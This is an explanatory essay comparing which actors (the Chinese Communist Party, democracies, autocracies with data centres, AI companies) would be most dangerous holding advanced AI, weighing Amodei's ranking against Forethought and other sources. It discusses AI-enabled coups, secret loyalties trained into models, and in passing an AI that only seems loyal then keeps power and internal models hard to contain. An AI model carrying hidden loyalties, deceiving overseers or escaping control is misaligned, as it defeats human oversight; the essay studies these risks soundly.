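# Which actors would be the most dangerous custodians of advanced AI?

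## Why would the danger lie with powerful actors rather than with criminals or terrorists?

Writers on AI risk usually separate two kinds of deliberate misuse. Somebody might use AI to destroy, for example by building a pathogen or knocking out a power grid, or to seize power, which means gaining control of one or more states by illegitimate means. These writers mostly associate destruction with terrorists and lone attackers, and power seizure with governments, armies and the companies that build AI. Discussion of power seizure also covers entrenchment, where people already in power make their hold on it very hard to contest or reverse. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei discusses both dangers and thinks the seizing of power deserves more worry, "likely substantially more so". Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies whose power is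 in question, so his reasoning needs checking.

Advanced AI here means systems that match or exceed top human experts in the fields that matter for gaining power, such as strategy, weapons research, cyber operations and persuasion. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set nearly the same threshold in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to such systems. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means a model smarter than a Nobel laureate across most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If such systems are obedient, a great deal depends on who gives them orders.

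### Who controls an AI system

A custodian is a person or organization that can decide what an advanced AI system does, through ownership, technical control or legal authority. A model usually has several custodians, because different people control different layers of it.

The company that trains a model shapes its behaviour and decides which requests it will refuse. Its staff can often use versions with few of the public version's safeguards. Training produces the model's weights, a very large file of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model without asking the company. Some companies publish the file, which makes the model "open-weight".

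OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. It also estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the share owned by five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at 71%. OpenAI was using perhaps 10% to 15% of the world total, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the combined share used by the best-resourced developers at probably under half.

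All of these are subject to the law. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the episode proves producer states have both the legal power and the political will to decide who may use these systems. It is good evidence that a government can block access to a model. It is less clear that a government could as easily compel a company to put a model to some new and ugly use, since that would need the help of the company's engineers.

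### Destruction and the seizing of power

Destruction on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and Amodei argues that few people have had both. Someone able to make and release a plague is probably a molecular biologist with a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the motive. It killed 14 people with sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts to produce anthrax and Ebola failed because it lacked the expertise. AI could supply that expertise to people who have only the motive. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that language models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, and models have become much stronger since.

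How much damage a weak attacker can do depends on the offence-defence balance, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains as the relative investment each side needs to win. In biology the attacker seems to have the easier job, because a pathogen spreads by itself while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may tilt the balance further, but one study is thin support for such an important claim. Small drones may also favour the attacker. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a swarm costs much less to build and fly than to defend against. Computer security looks more even, and Amodei has some hope that defenders there can keep up.

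When an attack takes few resources, the number of possible attackers matters more than the strength of any one of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people have the means to start an epidemic and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying successfully in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 63%. None of them has to be rich or in office. The real figure could be far lower, because the people with the means may have no motive. Amodei concedes that biological attacks may infect the attacker and require months of patience, and he would bet that attacks won't start as soon as they become widely possible. But he does not want to rely on that.

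Seizing power is different because it depends on the gap between the strongest actor and the rest. In a footnote, Amodei describes it as a matter of whether "one actor can amass enough strength to overcome everyone else". A million would-be dictators with equal AI would mostly get in one another's way, since each would have to beat all the others and the state as well. A large lead matters even where the technology favours neither side. Cyber attack and cyber defence might be balanced between equals, but a country whose AI was far ahead could still break into everyone else's systems.

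At the extreme, the gap would amount to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder could keep this advantage indefinitely, and reports that some strategists claim a country that alone had powerful AI might gain it by undermining nuclear deterrence. No terrorist group is in a position to gain such an advantage.

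Spreading advanced AI widely puts it within reach of more potential mass murderers, but Forethought argues that it also makes a takeover harder, because actors with the same tools can keep each other in check. As a compromise, the report proposes sharing strategic advice and general intellectual work as widely as possible, while having several independent overseers monitor weapons research and the strongest hacking abilities.

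### Could a weak actor seize power anyway?

The footnote is a rule of thumb, and theft is the most obvious possible exception. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that weights can be copied worldwide and are hard to recall, so a gang that stole the file would have the same model as the company that trained it. But using the model effectively also takes computing power, data, people and working routines. To run millions of copies, the gang would need a very large data centre, which few organisations own. The company would also still have the original, so the gang could at best match its software while remaining far behind on chips. That falls well short of exclusive access, where a few people can use much stronger AI than everyone else. A government, which is already a powerful actor, could be much more dangerous with a stolen model because it might have the data centres and an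 army.

Weak actors don't have to steal open-weight models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one of the best, Kimi K3, in July 2026, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers compared it with closed models. On 41 tasks that required a working attack on recent flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, which is the most serious result. The most capable closed models did so on about 20. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole intrusion in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of them. Even so, a criminal can now use a free model to run an autonomous break-in against a poorly defended network. That is enough for extortion and sabotage,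 but not nearly enough to overcome a state whose own agencies can use better models.

It is harder to dismiss the danger from actors who have little public power but hold an unusual position. A senior employee at an AI company, or a foreign spy with access to its systems, might give a model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. If armies later deployed that model's descendants in their weapons, the descendants could inherit the loyalty. Forethought considers company leaders more likely to do this, since they have more authority over the training process and could have AI systems do all of the work. Hackers could also try to capture autonomous weapons that a state had already deployed, though capturing enough of them at once would probably take cyber abilities well beyond everyone else's. MacAskill and Moorhouse also raise the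 possibility that a non-state actor might build an automated army from scratch, and they give a company at the technological frontier as an example of one that could do so quickly.

Ordinary coups show that the footnote is also too demanding, because plotters do not have to be stronger than everyone else combined. A well-placed colonel can therefore matter more than a billionaire. By Forethought's count, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some of the plotters had only a few battalions but managed to keep other forces from intervening.

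These cases fit the footnote, if loosely, because Amodei names "the most powerful actors and/or those closest to AI" and nearly all the cases depend on closeness to AI or to armed force. He leaves out of the footnote one link between the dangers, which is that weak actors can give strong ones a pretext. A leader who wants emergency powers can exploit a terrorist attack, or stage a cyberattack and blame a foreign state, as in one of Forethought's scenarios. Elsewhere in the essay, though, Amodei warns that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state.

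### The need for human cooperation

Much of the recent literature relies on a second argument for watching powerful actors, which is about how rulers exercise power rather than their relative strength.

Even dictators depend on other people, because they need soldiers to use force, civil servants to govern and workers to run the economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse, drawing on the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, describe a coalition of supporters that administers the state and holds off uprisings, but can abandon or overthrow a leader who disappoints it.

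The people a ruler needs can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers can decline to fire, officials can stall, and workers can strike. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, adds that political scientists model coups as coordination games. Each officer wants to end up on the winning side, so a plotter has to convince many people at once that the plot will succeed. In mature democracies, soldiers expect each other to stay loyal to democratic institutions, which makes coups rare. People often obey cruel orders, as state massacres show, so the claim is only that the possibility of refusal limits what rulers dare to order. Amodei similarly argues that today's autocracies need humans to carry out orders, and that humans often have limits to how inhumane they will be.

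If AI systems can do this work while obeying one person, there is no longer anyone who can refuse to do it. A ruler does not have to plan this from the start. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how competition between armies would push towards it anyway, as commanders compare human operators with systems that are faster and perhaps cheaper. It also raises the question of whether military AI can leave any room for human disobedience. Once the replacements are in place, a mutiny or a general strike does the ruler little harm, and the ruler can then replace the allies who helped with the takeover.

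Seizing power with AI would probably take much less automation than people tend to imagine. Forethought reasons that the danger could be serious before an army is fully automated, since a few battalions have been enough for coups in the past. Amodei worries about too few "fingers on the button", where a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Automation could come earlier on the civilian side, because surveillance, censorship and selective prosecution are largely office work, and governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use in full. A ruler could take power long before being able to do without the population altogether, which would require robots to do the manual labour of an entire economy. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1,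 but robots that match people at every task will require significant further progress.

The argument's weakest premise is that AI systems will obey. Developers could train them to follow the law and refuse illegal orders, and armies could require several officials to approve any large operation. Forethought recommends both, and accepts that AI systems would not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. A system that refused unlawful orders would restore the check that human refusal has provided. But the people who choose the design include the people it is meant to restrain. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable-sounding reason to ask for weapons that obey the commander-in-chief, and in a war scare few officials would want to delay deployment over the wording of the rules on obedience. Disobedience could also be dangerous, since an AI system that only seemed loyal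 might carry out a coup and then keep power for itself.

The evidence is also indirect, because no ruler has yet held on to power with an automated army. The argument is an inference from how government works, but it seems a strong one, because its premises concern either familiar facts about rule or abilities that AI companies openly aim to build. It applies much more to the powerful than to terrorists. AI could give a terrorist cell plenty of labour, but the cell has no army to automate and no authority to order the change, and the police are looking for it.

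### What an extreme outcome would be

Not every gain in power from AI is a catastrophe. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), offer a test for the cases that are. They borrow from the sociologist Max Weber and treat power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. Extreme AI-driven power concentration is then a scenario that meets three conditions:

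- AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire sufficient power, whether economic, political, military or ideological.
- The actor uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people.
- The disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, in an order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

On the first condition, Stead and Hobbs distinguish uneven access to software from uneven access to hardware. A software lead can open gradually, rapidly if AI begins to improve itself, or instantly if somebody hacks a system or takes control of it by force or by law. Under the third condition, they split the argument from human cooperation in two. "Unitary leadership" means a head of state or company chief no longer needs a ruling circle of generals, senior officials or board members, any of whom could challenge the leader. "Human redundancy" means ordinary people lose the leverage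 they had as workers, soldiers and taxpayers.

The definition distinguishes between these actors fairly well. A terrorist who releases a pathogen may kill millions and still not meet it, because nobody ends up in control. A gang that extorts hospitals gains money and some power over its victims, but it cannot disempower a majority. A very profitable AI company could meet the first condition for years without meeting the second. A government that automated its police and then cancelled elections might meet all three. However, the definition does not cover likelihood, and it is little help in predicting which actors would try.

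Amodei bases his ranking of dangerous actors on three criteria, and puts the Chinese Communist Party at the top. Access to AI matters because an actor who can run or direct the strongest systems has the means of a takeover before anyone else does. Existing political power matters because its holder already commands soldiers and officials, and has the authority to replace them with machines. A history of repression is evidence that an actor is willing to coerce its own population and has the apparatus to do it. Amodei joins the criteria with "or", so it is unclear how an actor that ranks high on one compares with an actor that is middling on all three.

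## Who has ranked the actors, and do the rankings agree?

Amodei's ranking is the best known. It takes up four bullet points in an essay of about 20,000 words, published on 26 January 2026. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei lists the actors "in order of severity", but he doesn't say whether that means how likely each one is to seize or entrench power, how much harm would follow, or some mixture. Other writers list offices or routes to power, and some of his critics would change his order.

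### Amodei's four places

Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first. He considers China second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it. Its government is autocratic and already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which has used AI to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-west China. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China and in the autocracies that receive its surveillance technology. He says he has no animus towards China and that its own people would be the most likely victims.

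Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second, even though he wants them to have powerful AI so that they can resist autocracies. He compares them to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it. Democracies normally have rules that stop the army and the intelligence services from turning on the population. His American examples are the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army in policing. But AI tools need so few operators that a government might get round such rules, which are already eroding in some democracies. He imagines the US government recording everything people say to each other in public places, which would probably be constitutional. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens.

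Amodei ranks non-democratic countries with large data centres third. Most of them have no company that makes the most capable models, and their data centres are often built by companies from democracies. A government could seize a data centre and run an advanced model on it, but this would not enable it to develop better models. Amodei considers most of these governments less repressive than China's, and he doubts that the data centres pose much risk unless they are very large.

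Amodei puts AI companies last and finds it "somewhat awkward", as the head of one, to name them. They control large data centres, train the models and know best how to use them, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. But they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what an AI autocracy requires would be illegal for a company to build, or at least very suspicious. Propaganda is the main exception he mentions, since a company could use its own product to brainwash its customers.

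### One criterion at a time

Access to AI, political power and a history of repression each give a different order when applied alone.

China cannot come first on access, because Amodei places it behind the United States. His forecast that China may overtake the US partly makes up for this. But later in the same essay he argues that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will very likely arrive within those years. If he is right about both, and the US doesn't sell China the chips, the US will be ahead when powerful AI arrives. That lead could matter a lot. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. AI companies would also rank higher on access, perhaps first, given the expertise he credits them with.

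If political power means power over one's own population, the CCP comes first, since no election or independent court can remove it, and other autocracies would also move above the democracies. If it means power over other countries, the United States has the better claim to first place because of its larger military and its network of allies. Companies come last in both cases.

If the list ranked actors by repression alone, it should probably start with North Korea, which Amodei describes as more repressive than China but leaves out because it has no significant AI industry. China would be next, followed by at least some of the countries with data centres, and the democracies would drop to third or lower.

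So he cannot mean the "or" between his criteria quite literally. He writes that China is first because it is the country that most "combines" AI prowess, autocracy and a surveillance state, which suggests that an actor needs some of each. North Korea's absence from the list fits that reading. The companies fit it less well, because they are on the list despite having no record of state repression.

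Amodei never states how much weight he gives to AI capability, type of government and past record, and his evidence would support more than one order. He ranks China above the United States, so he must give type of government and record more weight than the American lead in AI. He also ranks democracies above the autocracies with data centres, so in that comparison the difference in AI must outweigh the other two factors. These judgements are compatible if the AI gap between the US and China is small and the gap between the US and a country with no frontier company is large. Somebody who thought the American lead was large could accept everything else in the essay and still put the United States first, and somebody who cared mainly about repression could put the data-centre autocracies second.

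### Offices instead of countries

Nine months earlier, Forethought had published an unranked list of what it considers the most likely sources of AI-enabled coups: the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The list names no countries because the report is about how one person or a small group could take over a state. That depends on who can give orders to the AI systems, which a chief executive, a president or a general may be able to do under any political system. Forethought therefore applies its account of the danger to both democracies and autocracies, though it designed its remedies for democracies.

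The country still affects how much damage a coup could do. Forethought argues that if a coup succeeded in the country leading in AI, which it takes to be the US now and possibly China later, the new rulers might end up effectively controlling the rest of the world.

A list of offices shows dangers that a list of countries hides. In "democracies competitive in AI", the likely culprit is a president or a general acting against the political system, though the label suggests that the whole system is the threat. Similarly, one leader could use AI to dispense with the rest of the CCP. But a list of likely coup leaders largely leaves out the danger from a ruling party that already holds power and only wants to keep it, which is a large part of what Amodei fears in China.

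Davidson, the lead author, gave rough likelihoods for some of these cases in a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He noted that elected leaders sometimes dismantle the limits on their own office, even where military coups are almost unknown. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Davidson thinks China and Russia are at "very large risk" of an executive coup because their rulers have already completed half or more of the steps. He added that a coup in China might simply cement the existing system.

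He put the chance of a coup in the United States at 10%, a figure he called "very made up", and attached no time period to it. He thought it fairly likely that a very small number of companies would develop superintelligent systems and that their chief executives would use them to gain some extra influence. He thought it less likely that somebody would do something egregious, such as building a secret loyalty into a model, and that the plan would then work. Two steps at 40% each give 16%, which he treated as roughly 10%. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, since a company and a head of state offer separate routes to a coup. If each route had a 16% chance and the two were independent, the chance of at least one coup would be about 29%. A small change in the reasoning can therefore nearly triple the number, so it shouldn't carry much weight in comparisons between countries.

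Davidson gave no separate figures for companies and heads of state, but his comparison of their difficulties is more useful than the 10%. A company has exclusive access to its best models by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene heavily in their development to get it. But a company would have to keep any loyalty it built into a model secret. Someone with a new testing method might discover that loyalty in a stored copy five years later, and employees or training records might expose it sooner. Automated armies would also probably rely on hundreds of specialised systems, which contractors and military reviewers would inspect, so a loyalty hidden in one general model might not spread to the weapons. A president can act openly and claim a legitimate reason for each step. Davidson saw considerations on both sides, but thought companies faced a much higher technical hurdle.

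The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours does not rank actors. Its profile *Extreme power concentration* instead describes how a small number of people could end up making all the important decisions:

- **Power grabs.** Somebody might turn an automated army on the state through a flawed chain of command, a secret loyalty or hacking. An actor with an overwhelming advantage in AI labour might also talk others into ceding power, or quickly build a secret force of its own.
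- **Economic forces.** If AI companies provided most government revenue, governments would have less reason to serve their citizens. A country or company that kept a monopoly on AI and outgrew everyone else for long enough could end up with more than 99% of the world's resources. The first actor with advanced space technology might claim resources beyond Earth.
- **Epistemic interference.** Secrecy, very fast change and AI advisers with a bias towards their makers could all prevent people from noticing what was happening and organising against it.

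The experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which of these routes matters most. The economic route casts doubt on Amodei's decision to rank the companies fourth, because a company that pays most of a government's bills may not need an army or legal authority of its own. Amodei discusses concentrated wealth elsewhere in his essay, under economic disruption, so he may not have counted it when ranking the companies.

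One of the profile's scenarios also shows how a company and a government could merge. A fictional firm, Apex AI, wins three of the nine seats on a council that controls all American AI development, and supplies the council's AI advisers and security systems. By 2035 the executives of Apex and one other company could openly take over, but they don't need to, because their systems steer every major decision. It is hard to say whether this scenario belongs under the second or the fourth place in Amodei's ranking.

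| Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | Governments and companies | 1. CCP; 2. democracies competitive in AI; 3. non-democratic countries with large data centres; 4. AI companies |
| Forethought, April 2025 | Offices | Leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, in no order |
| Davidson, speaking to Filan, 2025 | Countries and types of coup | China and Russia at very large risk; United States about 10%; higher technical hurdle for companies than for heads of state |
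| *Extreme power concentration* | Routes to power | Power grabs, economic forces and epistemic interference, with no ranking of actors |

Amodei and Forethought agree on who belongs on the list. Both include the governments of countries with strong AI and the people who run AI companies, and neither says much about outsiders. Davidson's remarks also fit Amodei's view that China is more exposed to AI-enabled autocracy than the United States. The sources agree much less about where the companies rank.

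### Objections to the ranking

Amodei's ranking puts AI companies last, which invites suspicion because he runs one. The New Republic reported in June 2026 that Anthropic was nearing a valuation of $1 trillion before going public, and mocked Amodei for offering a plan to protect people from the products that were making him rich. Putting China first also suits Anthropic, because it strengthens the case for export controls that hold back Chinese competitors and for supplying AI to American defence agencies.

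Amodei recognises that AI companies are dangerous too. He writes that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is unlikely to be adequate for them. He suggests that they publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power unaccountably, and not to turn their products into propaganda. These proposals address the danger, but they don't justify his ranking. Davidson's point about secrecy gives some support for placing companies below heads of state. It is much harder to see why a company that builds frontier models should rank below a government that only hosts someone else's data centre. Presumably Amodei thinks the government's army and police force make up for the difference, though he doesn't argue this.

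Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* notes that companies came fourth, behind even the lesser autocracies, and comments only "Curious." Mowshowitz supports export controls on chips, so he is not defending the CCP. But he expects the advantage to go to whoever has the most capital and the most AI systems willing to cooperate with them. Ranking actors on that basis is close to ranking them by access alone, and would place companies much higher. He also thinks the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. He thinks AI removes the foundations of democracy more than it favours autocracy, because states will no longer depend on their people's cooperation.

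Amodei would probably reply that companies lack the legal authority and physical infrastructure for repression. This is reasonable for the near future, while police and courts can still restrain a company. It becomes weaker if a company's AI is strong enough to get around police and courts, which is the situation Mowshowitz has in mind.

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* makes the more basic criticism that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and does not by itself make the country a threat to others. It proposes judging the danger to other states by how aggressive each government is. It argues that the United States is by far the worse offender, citing the invasion of Vietnam, the wars after 11 September 2001, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threat to take Greenland by force. It also warns that treating China as an existential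 threat could provoke the arms race that Amodei says he fears.

The distinction is a good one, and Amodei's list does mix what a government may do at home with what it may do abroad. His text contains two replies. The first is that repression at home is terrible enough to count without any conquest. Even if several powers kept each other in check, each could use AI to rule its own population in a way that nobody could overthrow. The second is that a country far ahead in AI might be able to dominate the rest, and if that country were a dictatorship, it could become a global one. The first reply seems to me a strong reason to fear AI in the hands of the CCP, but it concerns the danger to people in China. The second applies to any country with a large enough lead, and the United States is currently ahead.

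Davidson's interview suggests that the internal and external dangers are harder to separate than Current Affairs implies. He told Filan that the US is unlikely to dominate the world completely as long as power within it stays dispersed. Many of its political coalitions are committed to democracy and trade, and its AI companies would keep prices down by competing to sell their services abroad. A dictator who took over the country could order them all to charge extortionate rates and could ignore everyone else's interests. On this view, a country's political system does affect how it treats foreigners. The American wars on the magazine's list show that dispersed power has not prevented a great deal of aggression short of total domination. But the magazine's comparison is incomplete, because it leaves out Taiwan, which Amodei says is under cyberattack.

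### Amodei's later statements

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei ranked governments and companies closer together in danger than he had in January. He worries that AI will soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He points to the East India Company and to America's Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century period of powerful industrial monopolies, as times when companies captured the state or took on some of its functions. These examples count against his January reasoning, which relied on companies lacking a state's powers, because a company that captures a government acquires those powers.

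The June essay keeps the same order at the top. It still proposes that democracies form a coalition, share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. It treats the countries in third place somewhat more favorably, since governments less naturally aligned with the coalition could join if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression.

By September, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic CEO warns AI could outpace safety measures within a year*, he was also asking democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones on the pace of AI development. This partly meets what Current Affairs wanted, though he could support such coordination and still consider authoritarian governments the most dangerous.

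The same month, an interviewer for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* asked him whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he would accept some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, but that a single government could abuse AI "just as easily as a single company could". He was speaking off the cuff and did not offer a new ranking. But in January he had ranked companies last largely because abuse would be harder for them. If it would be just as easy for them as for a government, they could stay last only if they were less likely to try or would do less harm if they succeeded.

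## Does having the best AI make a company the most dangerous actor?

Judged on access alone, AI companies belong at or near the top of any list of dangerous custodians, because their staff use the strongest models first. But early access helps little with seizing power if rivals and governments have something nearly as good a few weeks later. The danger comes from exclusive access, and how exclusive a company's access is depends on its lead over other companies and on how many people inside it can use its strongest models.

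### Who has the chips and the strongest models?

Very few firms make the chips. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia took 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Ownership of the chips is a little less concentrated, but it is becoming more so. According to Epoch AI, five American firms owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, and Google alone owns about a quarter of the world total. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, find that 72% of computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, so most of it is within reach of one government.

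The companies that build frontier models are closer together than these figures suggest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of them were using in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chips:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
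| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running at the time. OpenAI had less than three times as much as SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and may not have been ahead of Google DeepMind. On this measure, no company was close to having exclusive access.

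The models give more cause for worry. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November, citing more than two dozen sources, that both companies had internal models far more powerful than any they had released. It also said an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

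Even the companies find the gap hard to measure. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release. Anthropic found it noticeably better than its strongest released model at many internal tasks, though the jump was smaller than the previous one. The company was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvement.

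AI companies now give some organisations access to capabilities that the general public doesn't have. By June 2026 Anthropic had given more than 200 companies and governments access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and organisations had spent two months lobbying for a place on the list. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) called this a new centre of power, because the two companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. In September OpenAI also limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). These programmes let a company hand out favours, but they also give some governments the same hacking tools as its customers.

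### How one company could pull ahead

Forethought expects the number of frontier projects to shrink, partly because of cost. Few newcomers can pay what the largest companies now spend. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft together made $230 billion of capital expenditures in that same quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*.

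So far, though, high costs have done more to keep newcomers out than to reduce the number of leading companies. Epoch AI offers a deliberately naive projection in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Even then, that computing power would be split between two companies, each with a strong reason to watch the other.

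The gap between companies could grow much faster once AI systems can do AI research. The first company to get there could use its systems to build better ones, which would speed up its research again. A short lead would then matter far more. If research ran at twelve times today's pace, for example, a three-month lead would equal three years of progress at the current rate, the gap that Amodei compared to Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Research might not speed up nearly that much, since experiments need chips as well as ideas. But Anthropic's August report noted signs of acceleration in its models' ability to automate research and development.

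At the current pace, a company that relied on hacking abilities for a takeover could not count on being the only one to have them for long. As of July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 had never managed the most serious kind of browser attack. By November, Bogaart and colleagues reported that another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because GLM 5.3 worked backwards from fixes that had not yet reached users.

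Governments could also deliberately put one project ahead of all others. A commission of the US Congress has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, and Forethought warns that pooling the country's chips and researchers in one project could give it a lead of many years. In one of its scenarios, the government appoints a director with very broad authority, who gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. A director in that position would have the same opportunity as a company's chief executive.

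Experts disagree about whether only a few actors will be able to build frontier AI. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 362 people between April and June 2026, mostly foreign policy specialists in North America. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46% expected only two or three actors to have this ability in 2035, while 54% expected dozens. Only 10% gave an answer near the middle of the scale. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. CFR recruited respondents from its own members and partner institutes, so the survey shows only what one well-connected group expects.

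### How access could narrow inside a company

A company with a large lead would be less dangerous if thousands of its employees had access to its strongest models. Many employees currently have such access. Anthropic's staff use their best internal models heavily for coding and other work, and more than two dozen people were in a position to talk to Axios about the debates inside the two companies.

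Forethought gives two reasons to expect this to change. First, as models become more dangerous, companies will probably restrict who may use the full versions, even among their own staff. A chief executive could ask to be exempt from the limits and monitoring, arguing that they slow work down or create legal liability, and employees would find it hard to refuse. Executives also influence who gets computing power, so they could assign more of it to their own projects. Second, researchers need access to the best models because they are building the next ones. If AI systems took over that work, a handful of senior people might be the only humans who still had a reason to use the models.

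Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report, told 80,000 Hours that AI would also make it far easier to turn money into labour. A billionaire who wants a thousand skilled people to do something has to find, persuade and organise them, and beyond a certain size organisations stop getting more efficient. None of this applies to copies of a model, although the number of chips still limits how many can run.

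Concern for safety may push in the same direction. Mills describes a debate within the companies about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. This would keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but it would also come close to exclusive access, since the companies would keep the best models for themselves and sell some of the results. Anthropic replied to Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, though it seems to have meant that models could get out of control. According to Mills's sources, the internal models have been hard to contain in tests, which is also an obstacle for plotters.

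External evaluators working inside a company could make it harder for the company to hide a lead. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reported that in September 2026 Amodei called for external evaluators with "employee-like access", and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. By December OpenAI had agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. This is an advance on April 2025, when Forethought found no requirement to disclose what internal models could do. But if executives shut their own staff out of the strongest models, evaluators with employee-like access might be shut out too.

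### Secret loyalties

Instead of using the best AI directly, an executive could build a secret loyalty into models that other people use. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* counts a loyalty as secret only if it is both intentional and undisclosed. This excludes a model with a political slant that nobody intended and a military system openly designed to obey the president.

Besides controlling training, company leaders have legitimate access and can give orders to the people responsible for detecting tampering. A foreign spy would have to gain access and then avoid those people. In 2025, Forethought judged that it would still be very difficult to tamper with a prominent model undetected, because this would take a lot of technical work by people who might reveal it. That protection weakens as AI systems take over the work.

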